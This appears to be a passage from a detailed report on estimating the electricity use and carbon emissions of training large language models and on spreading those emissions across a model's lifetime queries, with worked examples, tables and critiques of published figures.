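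The same steps work for a run of 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of the largest models. Suppose each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, and draws 1,400 watts including its share of the server and the building:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 97,000 MWh

97,000 MWh × 345 gCO2e/kWh ≈ 34,000 tonnes

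That is about as much electricity as 9,000 American homes use in a year. The carbon intensity is Google's location-based average for 2024.

The 1,400-watt figure agrees with measurements from the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, logged the power of the GPUs and multiplied it by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server and computing equipment, and by a PUE of 1.2. With these multipliers, their longest run used 1,423 MWh over about 1.05 million GPU-hours, or roughly 1,360 watts per GPU.

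The speed is less certain. An earlier Ai2 model, OLMo 2 7B, needed about 1.7 × 10^23 operations by the rule above. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) puts its training at 157 MWh for the GPUs and cooling alone. Including the rest of the server with the 1.74 factor and scaling to 10^26 operations gives about 163,000 MWh, two-thirds more than the example. A large company probably runs its chips more efficiently than Ai2 did, but few publish the speed they achieve. Google's averages for its own chips, which Schneider and colleagues reported per 10^18 operations, suggest a similar range. At those averages, 10^26 operations would cause about 32,000 tonnes of location-based electricity emissions on Trillium and 61,000 on the older TPU v5p.

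| Assumption changed | Electricity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97,000 MWh | 34,000 t |
| Chips achieve half the speed | 194,000 MWh | 67,000 t |
| 3 × 10^25 operations | 29,000 MWh | 10,000 t |
| French grid, 57 g/kWh | 97,000 MWh | 5,500 t |
| Gas burned on site, 640 g/kWh | 97,000 MWh | 62,000 t |

### How large the biggest runs are

For most commercial models, the number of training operations is itself an outside estimate, because developers keep it secret for competitive reasons. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases "considerably less". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that outsiders generally overestimate the computing behind Claude, according to IT之家's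 *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

For those models, the 97,000 MWh in the example is therefore closer to a ceiling than a central estimate. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the count includes post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from public data, replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that took more than 10^26.

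Outside estimates can change substantially, as Nesov's did. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, on hardware equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he cut the hardware estimate to about 25,000. Energy use depends on the type of arithmetic, so an operation count that doesn't specify it can leave the electricity uncertain by a factor of two.

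The disclosure gives little information about other companies. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. In *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (2026), Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues at Amazon put the largest reported training runs at over 200,000 MWh, which would mean about 69,000 tonnes at Google's location-based intensity. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates 15,000 tonnes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The paper presents the closeness of this estimate to an earlier one of 12,000 to 15,000 tonnes as a check on its method, but OpenAI hasn't published a total that could confirm either estimate.

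### What BLOOM's four totals count

An estimate from operations covers one run on busy chips. To see what this leaves out, analysts still turn to BLOOM, which an international research project trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022. It is a small run by current standards, but no other developer has itemised one so fully. Luccioni and colleagues' study of its emissions supports four different totals:

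| What the total counts | Emissions |
|---|---|
| Electricity for the GPUs in the final run | 24.7 t |
| The same, plus idle power | 39.3 t |
| The same, plus hardware manufacturing | 50.5 t |
| All the project's computing, including experiments | 123.8 t |

The smallest total, about 24.7 tonnes, is the final run's 433 MWh multiplied by the French grid's 57 g/kWh. It counts only the electricity the GPUs used for computation. Bashir and colleagues put this at 54.5% of the whole system's electricity use, with 32% for idle power and 13.5% for shared infrastructure.

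By these proportions, even the 39.3 tonnes must leave out the shared equipment, which would add about 6 tonnes. Adding idle power to the 24.7 tonnes in the ratio of 32 to 54.5 gives 39.2 tonnes without it.

An estimate's power boundary is the set of equipment whose power it counts, and most published training figures use a narrow one. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first Llama models, multiplies GPU-hours by the GPU's rated power and the PUE. This slightly overstates the electricity the GPUs themselves use. During the training of OLMo 2 7B, for example, each GPU averaged just over 600 of its rated 700 watts, and dropped to about 100 whenever the system paused to save a copy of the model. But the formula omits the server's processors, memory and fans, which by Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 use far more electricity than the formula overstates for the GPUs.

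Changing the boundary also distorts comparisons over time. Morrison, Smith and Strubell put the whole Olmo 3 project at 4,251 tonnes, about eight times the 493 tonnes of Ai2's earlier models, but the earlier study metered only the GPUs and cooling. Without the 1.74 factor, the Olmo 3 total would be about 2,500 tonnes, five times the earlier figure.

### Failed runs and experiments

The increase from 50.5 to 123.8 tonnes for BLOOM comes from work before and around the final run, mostly training smaller models and testing the results. The activity boundary determines how much of this work is counted. *BLOOM* (2022), the project's main paper, attributes 37% of overall emissions to the final run. That is probably a share of emissions from GPU electricity alone, since the fuller count gives 41% (50.5 of 123.8 tonnes). Dividing the 24.7 tonnes by the project total would give 20%, but the 24.7-tonne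 figure has a narrower power boundary than the total.

Other projects differ widely:

| Project | Final runs' share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Noor | 70% | Electricity |
| Ai2's models up to 2025 | 63% | Emissions, with hardware |
| BLOOM | 41% | Emissions, with hardware |
| Olmo 3 | 15% | Emissions, with hardware and synthetic data |
| Three large AI companies | 10–23% | Spending on research computing |
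| Moshi | 4% | Project emissions |

The second row is often misquoted. Ai2's development work emitted 159 tonnes over 813 runs and the final runs emitted 312, so development's emissions were about half of the final runs' and about a third of the total. Bashir and colleagues give the final run's share of the total as about 50%, and even the Olmo 3 paper, which shares two authors with the earlier study, describes development as about half of the total. Development's share therefore rose more steeply from the earlier models to Olmo 3 than that paper claims.

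Moshi is a speech model that a new laboratory built from scratch. A new team has to learn by experiment what an established team working with a familiar design can take from earlier results. Bashir and colleagues estimate that a whole project uses two to three times the computing of its final training run when the design is well understood, and up to 25 times when it is new. Moshi is an extreme case and a poor guide to text models, but it shows that no single multiplier fits every developer.

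Under ISO 14044, the life cycle assessment standard, analysts should justify anything they leave out, and practitioners usually allow exclusions below about 1% of energy or mass. Experiments are far above this threshold in every project in the table, so an estimate that covers only the final training run doesn't meet the standard.

Epoch AI estimated from the accounts of three major AI companies that final training runs took only 10% to 23% of their research computing spending. Dividing the example's 34,000 tonnes by these shares gives roughly 150,000 to 340,000 tonnes with experiments included. This probably overstates the model's emissions, because some of the spending goes to research for later models or unrelated products. Spending is also an imperfect measure of electricity use. Still, the estimate suggests that experiments could affect the total more than any uncertainty about how fast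 the chips run.

### Reasoning and synthetic data

Olmo 3 has the most complete public account of how a recent model came about. The family has two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and each comes in an ordinary version and a reasoning one. The project's emissions divide as follows:

| Part of the work | Emissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 t | 15% |
| Development | 2,757 t | 65% |
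| Generating synthetic data | 675 t | 16% |
| Hardware manufacturing | 172 t | 4% |
| Total | 4,251 t | |

Development took 82% of the GPU-hours, not counting synthetic data. Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute this to the number of stages in modern training. Each stage has its own settings to test, so it needs its own round of experiments. Development's share was lowest in pretraining, when the model learns from a huge body of text, at 68.5% of the computing, because the final run is so large. It was 97.5% in the next stage, when the team tested mixtures of selected data, and above 91% in every later stage.

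For a reasoning model, reinforcement learning uses the most energy of any post-training stage. The model writes many attempts at a problem, software checks which ones succeed, and training adjusts the parameters to make success more likely. Olmo 3's attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens. Post-training its larger reasoning model took 98 MWh, compared with 5.7 MWh for the ordinary version. Generating the attempts used 87% of the 98 MWh. The chips that adjusted the parameters were idle about three-quarters of the time because the attempts took so long to generate.

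The 98 MWh is still small beside the 1,515 MWh that the two larger models share for pretraining and other early stages, but when experiments are counted, reinforcement learning took 17% of all GPU-hours. Morrison, Smith and Strubell expect this share to grow as developers train models for agentic work, where each attempt can be much longer than an answer to a maths problem. That seems right, given how many tokens agents use when people run them.

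Synthetic data is text that models write for training other models. Producing it for Olmo 3 caused slightly more emissions than all the final training runs combined. The estimate of 675 tonnes is rough, though. The team assumed that each processor on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, drew 200 watts, and the figure can be reproduced only by using the energy overhead and grid carbon intensity of the Texas data centre where they trained the model. The total also leaves out the emissions from training the models that wrote the data. Fernandez and colleagues list other auxiliary models now used in development, such as those that score answers and the larger models from which smaller ones learn. Nobody has settled how much of the emissions from training these models to count toward the new one.

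### Why GPT-3 emitted twenty times as much as BLOOM

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has nearly the same number of parameters as BLOOM, but Bashir and colleagues give its training emissions as 502 tonnes and BLOOM's as 25. Most of the difference comes from the grid. GPT-3 trained on electricity at 429 g/kWh, 7.5 times the 57 g/kWh of the French electricity used for BLOOM. Dividing emissions by carbon intensity shows that GPT-3 also used about 2.7 times as much energy, roughly 1,170 MWh compared with 433 MWh. On GPT-3's grid, BLOOM's final run would have emitted about 186 tonnes.

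A model can take more electricity to train than another and still emit less carbon, if its grid is cleaner. *LLaMA* puts training emissions at 27 tonnes for BLOOM and 82 for OPT, a Meta model of similar size. But OPT's grid emitted 231 g/kWh, and the same figures imply that BLOOM's emitted about 57 and that BLOOM used a third more electricity. At the American average of 385 g/kWh, BLOOM would have emitted about 182 tonnes and OPT about 137.

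Ai2 trained two versions of its first 7-billion-parameter model at different sites. The run on LUMI, a hydroelectric supercomputer in Finland, used 149 MWh and was recorded as causing no emissions. The other run used 114 MWh and caused 70 tonnes of emissions. The real figure for LUMI is above zero, because reservoirs and dam construction cause emissions. At the 26.5 g/kWh that Llopis-Garcia uses for Quebec's mostly hydroelectric grid, the LUMI run would have caused about 4 tonnes.

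An outside estimate of training emissions can therefore be far off if it assumes the wrong location, even when the energy figure is right. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* estimates 220 tonnes for BLOOM, compared with published figures of 50 to 80 tonnes, because the calculation assumed the wrong location and electricity mix. Most of the paper's other estimates were close to published ones. When the developer of a commercial model doesn't name the training site, nobody outside the company can check whether an estimate assumed the right location.

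### What developers publish

Morrison, Na and colleagues collected what developers of small open models had disclosed about their final runs, and set it beside their own measurements:

| Model | Developer | Electricity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Meta | 81 MWh | 31 t |
| Llama 2 13B | Meta | 162 MWh | 62 t |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | Not given | 420 t |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta | Not given | 107 t |
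| Gemma 2B and 9B, together | Google | Not given | 131 t |
| OLMo 2 7B | Ai2 | 157 MWh | 52 t |
| OLMo 2 13B | Ai2 | 230 MWh | 101 t |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training emissions. Llama 3.1 8B is barely larger than Llama 2 7B, but training it caused over 13 times the emissions. Much of the increase comes from the amount of training text, which Meta raised from about 2 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion. Developers train small models for longer than they need to because a better small model is cheaper to run than a large one.

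Meta also changed its method between releases. Its first Llama paper used the average carbon intensity of the American grid rather than that of its own data centre. The Llama 2 paper didn't specify an intensity, though its table implies 383 g/kWh, close to the American average. For Llama 3, Meta used a regional figure. Google published one emissions figure for two Gemma models without the electricity used, so readers can't tell how much efficient training and clean power each contributed to the result. For this reason, Bashir and colleagues recommend that developers publish both energy and emissions.

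The companies behind the most popular closed models disclose less. In 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quoted, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Those figures don't show which chips Anthropic used, where it trained the model or how much electricity the training needed. An outsider can use such statements to put a rough upper limit on a training run, but not to estimate its emissions closely.

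### Updates and shared models

Commercial models don't always have a clear end date for training, because developers keep adjusting them after release with further reinforcement learning, safety training or newer data. Bashir and colleagues describe two ways to account for an update, and no standard prescribes either. Treating the update as a new model keeps the accounts simple, but the emissions per query jump at each release. Adding it to the original model's total avoids the jump, but the developer has to keep a running account and recalculate with each update.

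The choice of how to assign training emissions matters more when several releases share one pretraining run. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. All three may have started from the same pretrained model, although similar losses can't prove it. If they did, assigning the full pretraining emissions to each would count them three times, and assigning them only to the first would make the later two appear to have almost no training emissions.

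Open models raise the same problem between companies. Thousands of firms adapt a model such as Llama 3 to their own purposes. If each reported the full emissions of training it, the total would be thousands of times too high, and if none did, the emissions would not be counted at all. Bashir and colleagues suggest that only the original developer should report them, that the developer should publish an amount per download or per call for others to use, or that each company should declare a fraction and explain how it chose it. The industry has adopted none of these, so one estimate for a query to an app built on Llama may include all of Meta's training emissions while another includes none.

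## Dividing training emissions over a model's lifetime

The training term of the footprint formula divides the training total T, whatever it includes, by N, the number of queries the model answers in its life. The result is a, the amortised training charge per query:

a = T ÷ N

If answering one query takes an amount c, training's share of that query's footprint is

f = a ÷ (a + c) = T ÷ (T + N × c)

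Both formulas work in watt-hours or grams, as long as T and c use the same unit. The charge is an average and doesn't measure how much extra energy the next query will use, because training is already over.

### From 3% to 96%

Suppose training took 45,000 MWh, a little under half of the 97,000 MWh estimated above for a run of 10^26 operations. The model answers 2.5 billion queries a day for 18 months, and each answer takes 0.3 Wh:

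2.5 billion × 548 days ≈ 1.37 trillion queries

45,000 MWh ÷ 1.37 trillion ≈ 0.033 Wh per query

0.033 ÷ (0.033 + 0.3) ≈ 10%

OpenAI reported more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day in 2025, according to Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*. Few models get anywhere near that much use, and the result changes enormously with the number of queries:

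| Queries per day | Lifetime queries | Training charge per query | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5.5 billion | 8.2 Wh | 96% |
| 100 million | 55 billion | 0.82 Wh | 73% |
| 1 billion | 548 billion | 0.082 Wh | 21% |
| 2.5 billion | 1.37 trillion | 0.033 Wh | 10% |
| 10 billion | 5.5 trillion | 0.008 Wh | 3% |

After 150 billion queries, this model has used as much electricity answering them as it did in training. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* calls this the inference crossover point. At 2.5 billion queries a day, the model reaches it in two months. At 10 million a day, that would take 41 years, so the owner will retire the model long before then.

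Training's share of a query's carbon can differ from its share of the energy, because developers often train a model in one place and run it in others. Answering a query emits about 0.10 grams of CO2e if the electricity emits 345 g/kWh, Google's location-based average. At 2.5 billion queries a day, training would then account for about 2% of the carbon per query if it ran on the French grid, at 57 g/kWh, and 17% if it ran on gas burned on site, at 640 g/kWh.

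### The table by Bashir and colleagues

Bashir and colleagues at Amazon published a similar calculation in July 2026, also for a model that took about 45,000 MWh to train. They use two versions of T. The narrow one covers the final training run, with all the power the system drew and a published estimate for making the hardware. The wide one adds experiments and data processing, and uses the operator's own hardware data. Training's share of emissions per query comes out as follows:

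| | 10 million queries a day | 100 million | 2.5 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow T | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
| Wide T | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

Assuming a service life of 18 months, about 0.5 Wh per query and a wide T five times the narrow one reproduces all eight figures to within a percentage point. A factor of five looks high by the paper's own evidence. For BLOOM, widening T raises it from 50.5 to 123.8 tonnes, a factor of about 2.5, and using that factor instead would lower the 25% in the table to about 14%. Bashir and colleagues quote a fivefold difference for BLOOM, but they start from the GPUs' electricity alone, which is narrower than their narrow T. However, Epoch AI estimates that final runs take 10% to 23% of large companies' research computing, which implies a factor of 4 to 10, so five may suit a commercial developer better than BLOOM's ratio.

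Industry totals give a rough check. *An Alternative Trajectory* puts inference at 80% to 90% of AI computing, and the figures cited earlier are 70% for Meta and 60% for Google. If emissions are roughly proportional to computing, training and research together account for 10% to 40% of the total, which is compatible with the 25% for a very popular model and a wide T. These totals include AI systems that aren't chatbots, so they can't establish the share for any one model.

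Dividing 10,000 tonnes of training emissions by five billion requests gives 2 grams per request, many times the 0.12 grams that 0.3 Wh causes on a grid at 400 g/kWh. Training falls below a tenth of those electricity emissions only after more than 800 billion requests. Developers of footprint tools still often leave training out because they expect it to be negligible. When a user called ketsapiwiq asked the EcoLogits team to add it, in *Integrate LLM training impacts in the methodology*, the reply was that even 10,000 tonnes, divided by billions of requests, is negligible next to running the model, and that companies keep the number of requests secret. The reply was right about the secrecy, but billions of requests are far too few. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* treats training emissions per request as relatively small for widely deployed frontier models and recommends collecting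 data on inference first, but it considers training important for models with limited use.

Bashir and colleagues trace the disagreement over how to divide a model's training emissions to three problems: what to include in T (the boundary), what to count in N, such as queries or tokens (the functional unit), and how many of those units the model will serve (the lifetime). They think better measurement and shared rules can deal with the first two, but that the lifetime is a forecast no method can make certain.

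They multiply uncertainty factors of about 5 for the boundary, 6 to 25 for the unit and 2 for the service life, and conclude that two defensible reports on one model could differ by a factor of more than 100. The product is 60 to 250. If both reports give an average, the unit should be left out, because changing it shifts emissions from some queries to others without changing the average. The product is then about 10. The calculation also omits the uncertainty in daily use, which their own table shows is much larger.

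### A query, a token or a second of chip time

The unit matters to anyone who wants the charge for a particular query. Consider an invented service where nine in ten queries are ordinary chat questions, one in twenty asks about a 10,000-token document, and one in twenty needs 5,000 tokens of reasoning. Epoch AI's estimates for these lengths imply about 1, 8 and 11 seconds on one chip. With the average charge fixed at 0.033 Wh, each unit divides the training energy differently:

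| | Chat question | Question about a document | Reasoning query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 500 | 500 | 5,500 |
| Chip time | 1 s | 8 s | 11 s |
| Charge if each query counts equally | 0.033 Wh | 0.033 Wh | 0.033 Wh |
| Charge by output token | 0.022 Wh | 0.022 Wh | 0.24 Wh |
| Charge by chip-second | 0.018 Wh | 0.14 Wh | 0.20 Wh |

Dividing training emissions equally among queries makes short ones look worse than they are. The chat question's training share equals 11% of the electricity used to answer it, while the reasoning query's equals 1%. Dividing by output tokens corrects this for reasoning but treats the document question like ordinary chat, even though the chips worked eight times as long on it. Dividing by chip-seconds adds about 6% to the electricity of every query.

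This makes the chip-second the fairest of these units, and it works for images and speech too. But few operators record chip time for each request, and forecasting it means predicting both how many queries there will be and how much chip time each will take. Transport analysts face the same choice, because emissions per passenger-kilometre are fairer than emissions per vehicle-kilometre but require a forecast of how full the vehicles will be.

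For services that only handle text, Bashir and colleagues recommend dividing by tokens, either output tokens alone or input and output together, and giving a second figure based on computing time. Operators already count tokens for billing. The main weakness they see in this method is that a short answer can follow a lot of reasoning, but this is mostly a problem for outsiders, who see only the answer. Operators can count the hidden tokens too. Bashir and colleagues also consider dividing by revenue or another measure of value, but reject this for public reporting because a model would look cleaner the more profitably its owner sold it.

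N and c have to use the same unit. Hausfather's coding prompts each led to about 12 model calls. If a provider counts calls in N, an analyst has to multiply the per-call emissions by about 12 to get the emissions for one of those prompts.

### How long a model stays in service

N also depends on how long people use the model. Bashir and colleagues list lives of about 13 months for Anthropic's Claude 2, 14 for Meta's Llama 2, 16 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 25 for GPT-4, and suggest 13 to 25 months as a starting range. They count some lives to the model's deprecation and others to the arrival of a successor, so the figures aren't quite comparable. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists July 2025 as Claude 2's retirement date, which gives it a life of 24 months, almost double the paper's figure. More recent Claude models have had shorter lives, with Opus 4.1 lasting 12 months and Sonnet 4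 about 13, though the small Haiku 3 lasted 25. Anthropic now gives each new model an earliest retirement date a year after its release.

A model's lifetime can also differ between a chat app and the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record when models left ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the API shutdown date for the first version of GPT-4, and VentureBeat reported the date for GPT-4.5. OpenAI has scheduled the API shutdowns of the other models for between December 2026 and April 2027.

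| Model | Life in ChatGPT | Life in the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25 months | 36 months |
| GPT-4o | 21 months | 32 months |
| GPT-4.5 | 16 months | under 5 months |
| GPT-5 | 6 months | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 months | 17 months |

Neither column is a good measure of how long a model stays in heavy use. OpenAI (2026) reported that in January 2026, two weeks before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Most of its queries must have come much earlier. An analyst who multiplies a model's peak daily use by its full service life will therefore overestimate N, the number of lifetime queries, and underestimate the training emissions per query.

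The error can be large. If the model in the worked example answers 2.5 billion queries a day for only six months, and few after that, its training energy per query rises from 0.033 to about 0.1 Wh, and training's share of the total energy per query rises from 10% to 25%. Training energy per query would be lower if the next release used the same pretraining.

The long tail is also a reason to assign training emissions by query instead of by month, which is how accountants often spread the cost of equipment. If GPT-4o's final month were assigned the same emissions as its busiest one, each of the few remaining users would be responsible for hundreds of times more than each early user.

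### Counting GPT-4's queries

Kron (2026), in *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query*, estimated N, the lifetime number of queries, for GPT-4. Sam Altman said ChatGPT received 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025. Dividing that by about 730 million weekly users gives 3.4 queries a day per weekly user. Kron multiplied this rate by the number of users at different dates, from about 60 million at GPT-4's launch in March 2023 to about 530 million when it left ChatGPT, to get 1.4 trillion queries.

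Kron puts the training emissions at 10,000 tonnes, in the middle of estimates that run from about 4,200 to 15,000. The charge per query should be

10,000 t ÷ 1.4 trillion = 10^10 g ÷ (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 0.007 g

but the paper prints 7 × 10^-6 grams, a thousand times less. The denominator in the printed equation has three zeros too many, 1.4 × 10^15 instead of 1.4 × 10^12. Kron's prose contains a clue to the slip, since it describes the training charge as one to two orders of magnitude below the emissions from answering. That fits 0.007 grams, which is about a sixtieth of the 0.44 grams Kron estimates for a simple query. The printed figure would be about one 60,000th.

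A simple check would have caught the error. Dividing tonnes by millions of queries gives grams per query, so 10,000 tonnes spread over 1.4 trillion (1,400,000 million) queries is 10,000 ÷ 1,400,000, or about 0.007 grams per query. Likewise, dividing megawatt-hours by millions of queries gives watt-hours per query.

The number of queries looks wrong too. Another sentence in the paper puts it at 0.9 trillion, and adding up Kron's table of daily queries, with straight lines between the dates, gives only about 0.54 trillion by the time GPT-4 left ChatGPT. With that count, the charge is about 0.019 grams:

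| Version | Charge per query | Share if answering causes 0.12 g |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.000007 g | 0.006% |
| Corrected division | 0.007 g | 6% |
| Corrected division and query count | 0.019 g | 13% |

Kron ignores training emissions in the rest of the calculation. This is reasonable for the long agent queries the paper concentrates on, which emit about 13 grams each, but not for ordinary chat questions. As Kron acknowledges, many ChatGPT queries in those years went to other models, and the count leaves out API queries. If GPT-4 answered only a tenth of the 0.54 trillion queries, its training emissions would be about 0.19 grams per query, more than the emissions from the electricity used to answer.

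### Revising the forecast

A developer doesn't know N at launch, so Bashir and colleagues propose starting with a cautious forecast based on how long similar models lasted. The developer would revise the forecast every quarter or year as use becomes known, apply the new charge only to later queries, and calculate a final figure when the model is retired.

Growth in use can make a forecast wrong, just as early retirement can. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that figure at the end of July, and by early November Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users. At Kron's rate of 3.4 queries per user, that would be about 4.1 billion queries a day, about 60% more than OpenAI reported in mid-2025. Those queries go to several models, so the growth in total traffic doesn't show how much each model's traffic has grown.

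Scope3, a company that calculates the emissions of digital services, uses a similar method with monthly revisions and illustrates it with GPT-4o. ChatGPT's traffic had been flat for a year before GPT-4o's release, so a sensible forecast would have kept it flat. In June 2024 it rose by 55%. If the increase had lasted for the model's whole life, the correct share of training emissions per query would have been 35% lower than the forecast (1 − 1 ÷ 1.55). Bashir and colleagues give the shift as 40%.

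Companies treat query counts as confidential, so Scope3 suggests that a developer publish only the percentage of training emissions it has not yet assigned. Nobody could work out the emissions assigned to each query from that percentage alone. If the developer also published the per-query figure, a competitor who knew the training total could calculate the number of queries. A developer that wants to hide its traffic can therefore publish the per-query figure or the training total, but publishing both would reveal the traffic.

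If a developer retires a model earlier than planned, part of T is never assigned to any query. Suppose the developer of the 45,000 MWh model plans for 18 months at 2.5 billion queries a day and assigns 0.033 Wh to each query. If it retires the model after 12 months, it has assigned 30,000 MWh, and 15,000 MWh remain unassigned.

The developer could avoid leaving part of T unassigned by raising the charge as soon as it knows the new date. If it decides after nine months, when half of T is still unassigned, each query in the last three months would have to carry 0.1 Wh, three times as much as an identical query the month before. Bashir and colleagues want the final calculation to spread all of T over the queries the model actually answered, which gives 0.049 Wh per query, and to correct the figures already published. This is fairer, and it stops a developer from making its model look good with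 an optimistic forecast. However, any business customers that have already used the old charge in a published annual report would have to revise it.

Dividing training emissions over a model's lifetime matters only for figures per query or per product. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's standard for companies, a developer counts emissions in the year they occur, so its accounts for that year include all of a training run's emissions, regardless of whether or how long the model is used.

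### Models whose use nobody can count

When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, even the developer can't know N, the number of queries the model answers over its lifetime. People run copies on their own machines or through hosting companies, and nobody collects the totals.

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* covers only training, partly because anyone can reuse and modify the model, which puts its use outside the control of the researchers' consortium. The study assigned Lucie, a French open model, a share of the Jean Zay supercomputer's emissions based on the GPU time it used. Training took 574,564 GPU-hours at 36.7 grams each, including emissions from manufacturing the equipment, for a total of 21 tonnes. Dividing that total by Lucie's lifetime queries gives 2.1 grams per query if it answers 10 million, and 0.01 grams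 if it answers two billion.

Bashir and colleagues suggest estimating the use of open models from download counts, samples of API traffic or surveys, and reporting the result as a range. Download counts are a weak guide because one copy may never be used while another serves all the customers of a large company. For most open models, the best answer is a table like the one at the start of this section, with a row for each plausible level of use.

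### Who carries the base model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data to adapt it to a particular job. The company that does this has its own training emissions to divide, and Scope3's *Fine-tuning* gives a formula for them:

charge per query = fine-tuning emissions ÷ (queries per day × days until the next fine-tuning)

In its example, a company fine-tunes a model every day, causing 12.8 kg of emissions each time, and the model answers 1,000 queries a day. Each query's share is 12.8 grams, about a hundred times the electricity emissions of an ordinary chat answer. Fine-tuning once a month instead would reduce that share to about 0.4 grams. The provider can also end a fine-tuned model's lifetime, as OpenAI does when it shuts down fine-tuned versions of its models together with the originals.

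Scope3's formula omits the emissions from training the base model, the one the company started from. Including them can greatly change the result. Raza and colleagues note that Meta reported 2,290 tonnes for pretraining the first two sizes of Llama 3. Suppose a company fine-tunes one of them, causing one tonne of emissions, and its version answers 100 million queries. Training emissions are 0.01 grams per query if the company counts only its own work and 22.9 grams if it also counts all of Meta's. If Meta's emissions were instead divided equally among a trillion queries answered by the two models across all their users, the base model would add only about 0.002 grams per query.

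That last division is the sensible one, but it needs the total that nobody can count. ISO 14044 offers other ways to divide a shared process among its products, and Bashir and colleagues find that none of them fits. Dividing in proportion to physical use requires the same missing total, and dividing by revenue requires figures that companies won't disclose. Widening the study to cover all the products together avoids the division, but it doesn't work here because a legal assistant and a homework helper built on Llama aren't substitutes for each other.

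The fine-tuning itself probably takes little computing compared with the base model's training, though Raza and colleagues estimate otherwise. They put the computing for the 146 documented derivatives of Llama 3 at between 0.5 and 3 times the 7.7 million GPU-hours of the original training. But they also estimate that each derivative took between 1 and 500 GPU-hours, so all 146 could have used at most 73,000 GPU-hours, or about 1% of the original. Reaching even half would take at least 7,700 derivatives at 500 GPU-hours each. There may be that many, because most users don't document what they make, but the 146 documented ones aren't evidence of it. The paper proposes a public registry where each modified model would list its base model and its own emissions, which would at least show how many there are.

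Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the work takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original (Orrick, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025). The rule determines legal duties and does not cover emissions. For Llama 3, the threshold would be about 2.6 million GPU-hours, thousands of times more than a typical fine-tune. If carbon accountants adopted the rule, they would leave almost all of the base model's emissions with the original developer.

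The Green Software Foundation ratified a new industry standard, the *Software Carbon Intensity for Artificial Intelligence* specification, in December 2025. The foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes separate scores, a provider score for developing and training a model and a consumer score for running it. Keeping them apart prevents two companies from both counting the same training run. But a business that reports only the consumer scores of the models it uses will leave out training, which could be more than nine-tenths of the footprint for a model with 10 million queries a day.

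## What one more query adds

If a user doesn't send a prompt, the emissions from training the model stay the same, and each remaining query's share of them rises slightly. A query's share of training emissions can therefore be a poor guide to how much sending it adds to total emissions.

An attributional assessment divides the emissions that occurred among all queries, so their shares add up to the total. A consequential assessment estimates how much total emissions would change if the user didn't send the query, and its results for individual queries needn't add up to the total. Suppose a server causes 100 grams of emissions an hour whether it answers 900 queries or 1,000. At 1,000 queries, each one's attributional share is 0.1 grams, but removing any one of them wouldn't reduce emissions.

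Google's 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini prompt is an attributional figure. Elsworth and colleagues include a share of the electricity that idle machines would have used anyway.

### When the machines are already on

The short-run marginal cost of a query is the extra energy it causes while the operator's chips and buildings stay the same. *Where Does the Energy Go?* gives measurements that make it possible to calculate this for one server, which has two GPUs and runs a 27-billion-parameter model. The last column below divides the extra power by the extra tokens per second, compared with the row above:

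| Requests per second | Server power | Output tokens per second | Average energy per token | Extra energy per extra token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,185 W | 401 | 2.96 J | |
| 2 | 1,265 W | 595 | 2.13 J | 0.41 J |
| 4 | 1,327 W | 1,158 | 1.15 J | 0.11 J |
| 8 | 1,354 W | 1,449 | 0.94 J | 0.09 J |
| 16 | 1,375 W | 1,494 | 0.92 J | 0.47 J |

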